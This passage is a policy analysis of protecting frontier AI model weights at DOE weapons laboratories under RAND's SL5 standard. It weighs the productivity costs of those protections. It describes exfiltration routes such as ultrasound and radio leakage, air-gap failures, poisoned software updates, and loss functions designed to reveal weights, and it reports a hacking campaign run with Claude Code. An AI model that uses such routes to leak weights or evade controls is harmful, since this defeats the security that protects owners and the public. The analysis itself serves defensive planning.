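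Researchers have also made infected computers send data without drives, for example as ultrasound from a speaker or radio signals from an internal cable. Under SL5, staff remove the speakers, but they can't remove every cable. Shielding would help. As with other leaked signals, encryption keys are in more danger than weights.

Isolation can also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that Secret and Top Secret networks that test for leaks recorded about 300 unintended communications a year with the outside. Most may be harmless, but a state with code already inside could wait for one. SL4 therefore requires software inside the protected setup that keeps trying to reach the internet, so the security team discovers an open route before an attacker uses it.

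### Break-ins through servers and software updates

The SolarWinds and SharePoint attacks began on systems with outside connections. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software, and customers installed the update. DOE said the code had reached only business networks. In 2025 attackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to China, exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. DOE said few of its systems were affected.

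An isolated network with no SharePoint server facing the internet would have avoided the SharePoint attack. It could still have received the tampered SolarWinds update, since someone has to carry updates in, but the malicious code could not have contacted its operators for the instructions it needed. Isolation would therefore have prevented both attacks from being used to steal weights, unless the attackers had prepared another way to get the data out.

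Simple measures also failed in a break-in at Idaho National Laboratory, a DOE site for nuclear energy research. The intruders entered through an application that still had its default password, on a part of the network that the laboratory had not fully inventoried. Investigators attributed the break-in to APT41, a group linked to China. Robert Roser, the laboratory's cybersecurity chief, described the incident at a conference covered in FedTech's *How Idaho National Laboratory Turned a Cyberattack Into a Zero-Trust Roadmap* (2026).

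Staff noticed the intrusion within 24 hours and disconnected all the internet-facing applications after about 36 hours. The monitoring software had detected the problem, but the laboratory had stopped it from reacting after users complained that it slowed their work. The incident shows that a protection included in a plan can be inactive when it is needed. It doesn't show a weakness in a classified cluster, because the public accounts concern internet-facing systems.

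This is also the strongest support for the pessimistic argument. A DOE laboratory could install SL5's measures and then relax them, as people relaxed rules at the CIA and in Idaho. Regular testing is therefore essential, but the risk doesn't rule out SL5, because RAND's definition allows for some failures, and a lapse on one network is weak evidence about a different network with several independent barriers.

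### "Nobody has stolen anything over the network"

The optimistic premise is true as far as public information goes, and the cases that came to light in 2026 do not change that. In August the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Chinese hacking operation. The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* reports that, according to an affidavit, the hackers hacked three unnamed DOE laboratories in September 2024. No public account describes them reaching a classified network there.

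Other agencies had similar incidents. In November, hackers breached an unclassified CIA and intelligence-community system, but a person familiar with the matter said the breach did not affect classified systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*). Earlier in the year, intruders also entered a Department of Homeland Security network for sharing sensitive but unclassified information, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say*).

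The Homeland Security case also shows why the absence of a reported breach is poor evidence of safety. DiMolfetta (2026), in *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed*, reports that staff first detected suspicious activity in the second half of May and then twice dismissed it as a false alarm. If they had dismissed it a third time, they might not have discovered the breach.

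None of the four insider losses in the table was discovered by monitoring the affected system. Investigators found Lee's copying while looking into a different suspected leak, police found the 2006 documents by chance, and journalists or WikiLeaks revealed the other two. The CIA task force admitted that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead of publishing it, "we might still be unaware of the loss." It thought the same would be true of most data on the agency's mission systems. A state that stole model weights would have good reason to keep quiet, because the owner might change its plans or look for the thief if it learned of the theft.

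Even when investigators discover a theft, the public may not learn of it for years, if ever. Nearly two years passed between the 2024 laboratory intrusions and the affidavit. A 1999 US intelligence assessment concluded that China had obtained classified nuclear weapons information through espionage, but the government has never publicly established how China got all of it. Some of it could have come from a classified computer, or it could all have come from human sources and paper documents.

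The absence of public cases can be weak evidence that no theft has occurred, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone puts the chance that a state has stolen data from a DOE classified network at 50 percent, and thinks the public would hear of such a theft one time in five. Hearing of none should lower the estimate only to about 44 percent. If the public would hear of four thefts in five, the estimate should fall to about 17 percent. The optimistic argument depends on the higher disclosure rate, and the CIA's experience is a reason to doubt it.

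Past cases are also an imperfect guide because model weights are a different target. A frontier model is far larger than the files in most of these cases, which makes it easier to defend. But OpenAI's model reached Los Alamos only in 2025, so states have had very little time to try to steal such a model from a classified DOE system. Decades without a publicly known theft of other material can't make up for that short record.

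### What states can do

The US intelligence agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025 called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. In March 2026, the FBI told Congress that hackers had entered some of the bureau's networks, and press reports later attributed the breach to China.

The Chinese operation announced in August shows how broad such an effort can be. According to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve, DOJ*, a private company in Nanjing ran hacking tools that infected devices in more than 130 countries and made attacks appear to come from those devices. The FBI says the company sells stolen data and hacking services to China's military and intelligence agencies. An official advisory on the group, IC3 (2026), tells organizations to isolate critical systems from the devices at the edge of their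 networks. DOE's classified networks are already largely isolated in this way.

Russia has also shown interest in American nuclear research. In July 2026, the United States and more than a dozen allies warned of a continuing Russian espionage campaign. Opening an email was enough to let the hackers take three months of a victim's messages and the organization's whole email directory. Their targets included nuclear installations and people interested in fusion (Lyngaas, 2026, *New warnings that Russian operatives are targeting the emails of US nuclear scientists*). Stolen email can reveal who administers a computer, who supplies its parts and who might be open to bribery, though it won't contain terabytes of weights.

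These campaigns probably understate what a top-priority operation could do. A contractor that scans the internet for many clients is looking for easy targets, whereas RAND's OC5 attacker spends up to $1 billion on a single target. To indicate scale, RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital implants. The largest states have presumably improved since then.

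AI makes attackers more productive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking operations more effective and efficient. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese government sponsored had used Claude Code to target about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but it published little technical evidence that outsiders could check, so the estimate is somewhat uncertain.

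Roser of Idaho National Laboratory expects AI to help attackers by writing realistic emails that trick employees into giving up their credentials, and by letting people with little technical skill carry out complicated attacks. The second effect matters for RAND's scale because the scale is based on what experts considered feasible for each class of attacker in 2024. If AI lets a criminal group find unknown flaws as well as a state could in 2024, some SL4 defenses belong at SL3.

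If AI helps attackers find software flaws faster, defenses that depend on flawless software will weaken, though defenders can use the same tools to find and fix the flaws first. A slow cable, a missing USB port or a guard who searches bags should lose much less of its value. SL5's hardware limits and physical rules may therefore stay effective longer than the rest of the list, provided that staff follow them.

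### How much certainty SL5 requires

RAND asks only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. This is a much weaker standard than certainty that the weights are safe, which no computer that people use can provide. A system could still meet RAND's standard after a single past breach, even though the breach would rule out certainty.

RAND's standard is still demanding, but meeting it might not be enough for the owner of the weights. A system that stopped 60 percent of top-priority operations would meet it, since it would stop "most" of them. If three states each tried once and the outcomes were independent, that system would have about a 22 percent chance of stopping all three. If it stopped 90 percent of operations, that chance would be about 73 percent. An AI company deciding whether to hand over its only copy should consider how many states are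 likely to try.

An ordinary classified cluster, where scientists and administrators can read the weights as a file, does not meet even this standard. An insider recruited by a foreign service could do what the CIA employee did, and a state with a thousand people and years to work would have a good chance of recruiting such an insider.

There is a much stronger case that a separate AI section with a text-only interface, sealed ports and a hardware limit on output would stop a top-priority state operation. It would plausibly stop most purely remote attacks, because the attacker would have to get code in and a large amount of data out across a gap. The public evidence doesn't support a confident answer on whether it would stop a state that combined a dishonest administrator with a compromised chip or update.

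Nevo wrote that no existing facility or security plan allows full use of frontier AI while defending it against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Limited use is less demanding, since a laboratory that only runs a finished model for a few hundred people needs less than a company that trains models. He proposed that DOE or the Defense Department begin with small pilot facilities for this limited use.

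He also proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion, deception and insiders' credentials. These exercises would provide far better evidence than any of the three arguments. A successful attack would show the laboratory which route to close, though a team's failure to get the weights in a few months would not prove that a state would fail over several years.

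## What the protections cost the people who use the models

A ban on writing code and running it immediately changes how a scientist works all day, which is far more disruptive than spending a minute a day getting past guards at a door. In RAND's interviews, the most controversial SL4 and SL5 measures were those that experts expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture, though estimates of the harm varied widely. How much a measure disrupts someone's work depends heavily on what they want to do with a model.

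| Use | In a DOE classified environment today | At SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering cleared users' questions | Yes | Works almost as before |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, if the model's owner agrees | In person on an isolated network, or through a very limited interface |
| Research that reads the weights | Yes, if the owner agrees | In person, with code that others have approved |
| Training a frontier model | Permitted, but the machines are small | At one site only, with screened data |
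| Serving the public | No | Needs devices that RAND could not find in 2024 |

### Answering questions

Los Alamos already runs o3 on Venado for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. At SL5, these scientists could keep asking it questions, because the text they read would use only a small part of RAND's monthly cap of 50 GB.

Automated agents would use up the allowance much faster. A program that receives 100 tokens a second from the model around the clock takes in about 1 GB a month, so around 50 of them would reach the cap. A laboratory that wanted hundreds of agents would have to run them next to the model and send out only their results.

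Some of RAND's other measures could block or flag legitimate work at a weapons laboratory. SL3 calls for software that blocks questions about dangerous content, and for alarms when a model produces large amounts of output that people can't read. A chemist may need to ask about high explosives, and a physicist may need a table of 50,000 numbers. The laboratory could loosen the filter, but the filter would then block fewer dangerous questions.

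SL4 also adds small random changes to a model's output, for example to the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. A person reading a summary wouldn't notice these changes, but they would cause small errors in data used to study how confident the model is.

### Fine-tuning

DOE's rules permit fine-tuning on classified systems. Whether the laboratory may fine-tune a commercial model depends on the contract, and the terms for o3 are not public.

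Under SL5, engineers can fine-tune a model only by working on the weights in person on an isolated network or by using one of the tamperproof devices that RAND proposes, which would accept only a few settings. RAND wants the settings limited because a flexible interface can leak the weights. For example, a user who can choose any loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training) can design one whose scores reveal the weights.

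Security staff would have to check each new formula before anyone used it in the device. This restriction would probably hurt a weapons laboratory more than an AI company. A company adjusting a chatbot may not mind, since it can mostly use standard formulas, but physicists often write their own, for example to penalize predictions that violate conservation of energy.

### Research that reads the weights

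Interpretability researchers record the numbers a model computes as it runs. A model with 100 layers that computes 16,384 numbers per layer for each token would produce 3.3 MB of data per token, at two bytes per number. RAND's suggested quota of 1 GB a month per researcher would cover about 300 tokens, or around 230 words.

RAND reasoned that a person can't read more than about 100 bits a second. Over a month of eight-hour days, that is about 8 MB. The quota is therefore generous for anything the researcher reads herself but tiny for data that another program has to read, so the analysis must run beside the weights.

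The draft SL5 standard allows that, but Thiergart and colleagues admit only tested and signed code. If approval takes one day, a researcher running ten experiments, each based on the result of the last, would need ten days for work that might otherwise take an afternoon. She could first test her code on a less sensitive model outside the enclave, which would catch ordinary bugs but not show her what the protected model does.

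Researchers can avoid much of this burden by using published models. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of weights that anyone can download, so a laboratory can let researchers experiment freely on such a model, as long as nobody has trained it on secrets. But the results may not apply to a more capable model.

### Training a frontier model

DOE's classified machines are large by scientific standards. Los Alamos describes Venado as the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world in August 2025, and Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer has led the Top500 ranking. The table's power figures for both machines come from that ranking. For comparison, xAI and OpenAI's partners have been building AI sites of about a gigawatt each.

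| Machine or site | AI processors | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Venado | 2,560 | About 1.7 MW |
| El Capitan | 44,544 | About 30 MW |
| Largest commercial AI sites of 2026 | Hundreds of thousands | About 1,000 MW |

A gigawatt is more than 30 times El Capitan's power and about 600 times Venado's. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took about 31 million processor-hours on NVIDIA H100s. Venado's chips are of the same generation, so training that model would occupy the whole machine for more than 16 months. El Capitan might do it in a month if its AMD processors did as much work per hour, but the weapons program would have to give up the machine for that time. Leading models in 2026 have probably used far more computing than Llama 3.1 did.

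DOE could not make up the difference by joining its laboratories' machines, because the draft standard requires each weight enclave to be in a single facility. Some training methods do need much less communication between sites. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes a method called DiLoCo, in which groups of processors train separately and combine their results only occasionally, for example every 100 steps.

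An exchange every 100 steps would still be too frequent for a courier with encrypted drives. If each step took ten seconds, 100 steps would take less than 17 minutes. Sites that exchanged drives once a day would go 8,640 steps between exchanges, and it is unknown whether a frontier model would train well on that schedule.

### Serving the public

A DOE classified system can't serve the public because its users need clearances. The draft SL5 standard also rules out serving the public, because it calls for an isolated network with no publicly accessible components.

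RAND's 50 GB output cap would rule out a service on the scale of ChatGPT even if a connection existed. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If the average answer were 1,000 characters long, ChatGPT would reach the cap in about half an hour.

RAND's tamperproof devices are meant to address this problem. Without them, a company could sell a weaker model from ordinary servers and keep its best one for internal use. The company would then lose what customers would have paid for the better model, and the public would wait longer to use it.

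### Simulation data and the 50 GB cap

The weapons laboratories don't publish how much data their classified simulations write or how much the laboratories send each other, but El Capitan's design gives a sense of the scale. With 128 GB of memory per processor, a simulation running on 1 percent of the machine has about 57 TB. If it saves half of that as a snapshot, the file is about 28.5 TB. Sending one snapshot from Livermore to Los Alamos under a cap of 50 GB a month would take more than 47 years.

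A cap on outgoing data would end shared simulation work if it applied to the simulation network. If it applied only to a separate AI enclave, scientists could still send simulation snapshots to each other. They could also copy a whole snapshot into the enclave for the model to analyze, because the cap wouldn't limit incoming data.

The table shows what could come back out of such an enclave.

| Output | Size | What 50 GB a month allows |
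|---|---|---|
| A page of text | 3 KB | About 17 million pages |
| A detailed plot | 500 KB | 100,000 plots |
| One quantity, such as pressure, predicted at a billion points | 8 GB | Six predictions |
| A scientific model with 3 billion parameters | 6 GB | Eight copies |
| A simulation snapshot | 28.5 TB | One every 47 years |

Under the cap, scientists could still use models to read reports, write code, plan experiments and interpret simulations. They could not use a large model in place of a simulation and get the full predicted fields unless they also ran the next stage of the calculation inside the enclave. That would move more software and more people's work next to the weights.

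The monthly rate would do little to protect the scientific model in the table, because a thief could take all 6 GB in less than four days without exceeding it. Los Alamos National Laboratory trained a model of that size on Venado to predict how materials break, before the machine moved to the classified network. Most scientific AI models have had fewer than a million parameters, according to the laboratory, and would fit in a single email.

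The draft standard requires other controls for models this small. For much of DOE's own AI work, the cap would add inconvenience but very little protection. The laboratory would do better to keep its small models on the ordinary classified network, where clearances, searches and sealed ports already protect everything.

### Waiting for people, rooms and approvals

A new researcher without a clearance should expect to wait about five months. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that DOE's initial Top Secret cases took between 144 and 174 days on average in fiscal 2024, compared with 82 to 98 days for Secret. A Q clearance should take about as long as Top Secret, because both require the same investigation.

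Those averages cover only the fastest 90 percent of cases. Someone with close relatives abroad may well be in the slowest 10 percent, since investigators have more to check. The wait also varies a lot from year to year. ClearanceJobs (2018) reported an average of 385 days for Top Secret, including 344 for the investigation. By early 2022 the average had fallen to 105 days, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Secret Clearance Processing Times Hit Lowest Number This Year* (2022), but by 2024 waits were longer again.

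The latest figures, from ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025), show that an initial Secret clearance took 96 days, five fewer than in the previous quarter. Top Secret reinvestigations took 239 days, 31 more, though a reinvestigation doesn't normally stop someone from working.

Many AI researchers can't apply at all. Good counts of their citizenship are scarce, but where they went to college is a rough substitute. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 37 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China. Some of the 63 percent who studied abroad have since become citizens, so the share of noncitizens is probably lower, but it could still be large enough to break up most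 research teams.

The computer needs approval as well. DOE publishes no average time for authorizing a system, but common estimates for other agencies run from six months to well over a year. On Venado, almost seven months passed between OpenAI's agreement with the laboratories and Los Alamos National Laboratory's announcement in August 2025 that o3 was running. The laboratory had always planned to move Venado to a secure network, so a project that started from nothing could take longer. By the time of the announcement, o3 was already a generation old, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier.

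Secure offices are not especially expensive by the standards of AI companies. Builders' estimates for SCI rooms vary widely but are typically about $350 to $1,000 a square foot. At 150 square feet per person, offices for 100 researchers would cost roughly $5 million to $15 million, much less than the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4. The rooms are more of a burden on the people inside, who have to leave to talk to a colleague at another university because the draft standard bans phones, cameras and microphones.

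Staffing costs recur every year. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 4.2 full-time employees working 40 hours a week, before vacations and sick leave. Keeping two armed guards and two trusted operators on duty at all times would take about 17 people. The security team of about 100 that RAND describes for SL4 would cost about $25 million a year if each member cost $250,000.

### Bringing in data and software

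Copying data into an isolated network is quick. RAND mentions a rumor that GPT-4's training data came to more than 10 TB. A drive that reads 2 GB a second could deliver 10 TB in under an hour and a half.

Checking the data takes much longer. If the screening software required by the draft SL5 standard flagged 0.1% of 10 TB of text, human reviewers would have 10 GB to read. At 250 words a minute, that would take about 110,000 hours, or 55 years of full-time work for one person. The draft lets a company review a sample instead, and it would have little choice with data sets of this size.

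When screening software improves, the organization may also want to rescan old data, so Thiergart and colleagues tell it to record which version of the software checked each item.

The protections also deliberately delay software changes, for example through SL4's 24-hour wait. RAND warns that a security review of sensitive actions at SL3 may cause a significant delay, but gives no figure. Public sources also don't show how long patches take to reach DOE's isolated clusters, so outsiders can't tell how far the laboratories are from meeting SL3's seven-day deadline.

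Breakdowns could also last longer. If an encryption device between two sites fails, the safe response is to cut the link. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet worked out how to provide backups for such devices, so scientists at one laboratory might lose access to a model at another until someone replaced the device.

### The Los Alamos shutdown of 2004

In July 2004, staff at Los Alamos could not find two classified disks listed in the inventory. A week later, a laser injured a student's eye. The laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, suspended almost all work. Lower-risk work resumed fairly soon, but the rest restarted in stages, some of it not until early 2005. The energy secretary also halted work with classified removable disks at DOE's other sites until they had checked their inventories.

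Investigators concluded that the missing disks had never existed. Staff had created bar codes and listed them in the inventory but never used them on real disks.

NNSA estimated that the shutdown cost about $370 million, while the laboratory estimated about $120 million. These figures equal about 17 and 5 percent of the laboratory's annual budget, which was then around $2.2 billion. GAO reviewed the shutdown in 2005 and found the total cost uncertain. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count as a loss, since employees were still paid and many spent the time on safety reviews and training that had some value.

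The shutdown is weak evidence of how much strict security burdens everyday work, because a safety accident contributed to it and the director could have closed one group instead of nearly the whole laboratory. It is better evidence of how much a false alarm can disrupt. SL5 would add many more checks, including frequent inspections of every device on the isolated network, and any of them could turn up a discrepancy that is only a clerical mistake. A laboratory that adopts SL5 should decide beforehand how much work to stop while it investigates a discrepancy, and should keep as few removable drives as possible so that it is less likely to lose track of one.

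### Ways to reduce the cost

RAND argues that narrow interfaces can greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity. This seems right for people who only ask the model questions, because they never needed the weights and lose almost nothing when the laboratory removes their access to them. An interface helps less with fine-tuning, and least with research on a model's internal workings, because nobody can list in advance every operation a researcher will want.

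A separate enclave keeps the strictest rules away from everyone else's work, and it may not need much hardware. Each of Venado's 2,560 AI processors has roughly 96 GB of fast memory, so 11 of them could hold a 1 TB model. Even ten copies, to serve more users at once, would occupy only about 4 percent of the machine. The laboratory would also need extra processors for the calculations and separate storage, but it would not have to give up a whole supercomputer.

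The draft standard suggests saving bandwidth by having the protected model send out only a short plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out. This works only if those models can follow the plan, and someone who steals the plans may learn a good deal about the research.

Clearing more people would shorten the wait for a model's first users, and DOE could probably process them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Quarterly DOE Timeliness Performance Metrics* (2020) records 2,719 initial Top Secret decisions in the second quarter of fiscal 2020. Another 500 AI researchers would increase that quarter's total by less than a fifth. But faster processing wouldn't help researchers who aren't citizens or who would rather change jobs than accept the monitoring.

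Purpose-built hardware could restore the most freedom to users, because a chip that cannot release the weights relies less on rules about who touches it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes principles for a system in which protected hardware runs the model while hiding users' data, the model's weights or both. Hiding both would suit a company and a weapons laboratory, since neither wants the other's staff to read its secrets. The system would include a special environment for building the protected software, so researchers would still have to wait for approved versions. It would also help much less with training, where RAND left open how protected devices could share updated weights.

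### Nevo's proposal for a national effort

In 2025 Nevo proposed that the government develop the missing technology and build the facilities itself. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the work over two to three years with agencies including DOE, the Defense Department and the NSA. They would fund better chips, safer software and stronger vetting, and speed up clearances for important people in the industry.

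The buildings would come in stages. Officials would first study whether existing government and commercial sites could be converted. Small pilot facilities would then run finished models, serve government users and take in any model found after training to need stronger protection. Full-scale SL5 data centers would follow. Nevo puts their cost at "tens of billions" of dollars and wants the government to own and run them through partnerships like those at DOE's laboratories.

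He argues for public money because a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft and loses ground to competitors if it alone pays for protection. He also argues that preparing for SL5 need not slow anyone down, because the government would be creating an option it could use later if models became important enough.

The budget is hard to judge because Nevo doesn't break it down or say how much computing it would buy. NNSA's entire request for fiscal 2027 was $32.80 billion, so full-scale facilities could cost as much as a year of the nuclear weapons program. A taxpayer might ask why the public should pay to protect very valuable companies when the government could make those companies pay. Nevo leaves room for such a requirement, but the public would first pay much of the cost of government-owned data centers.

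The schedule looks optimistic compared with the five years RAND gave as an example in 2024. A data center built early might also be out of date by the time anyone needed it, since each generation of AI chips tends to need more power and cooling than the last.

The argument for keeping options open is sound for research and planning, but using the option would still disrupt people's work. Researchers who moved into a facility run like a weapons laboratory would face the same waits for clearances and approved code, and colleagues without clearances would have to stay behind. A company would have to decide whether the protection was worth that disruption just when its model had become most valuable and its competitors were moving fastest.

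These objections apply mainly to the full-scale centers. The pilots would need far less money and computing power, and RAND's August 2026 study suggests that they would not have to wait for new technology. They would also serve cleared people who want a model's answers but don't need its weights, who are the users who give up least under SL5.
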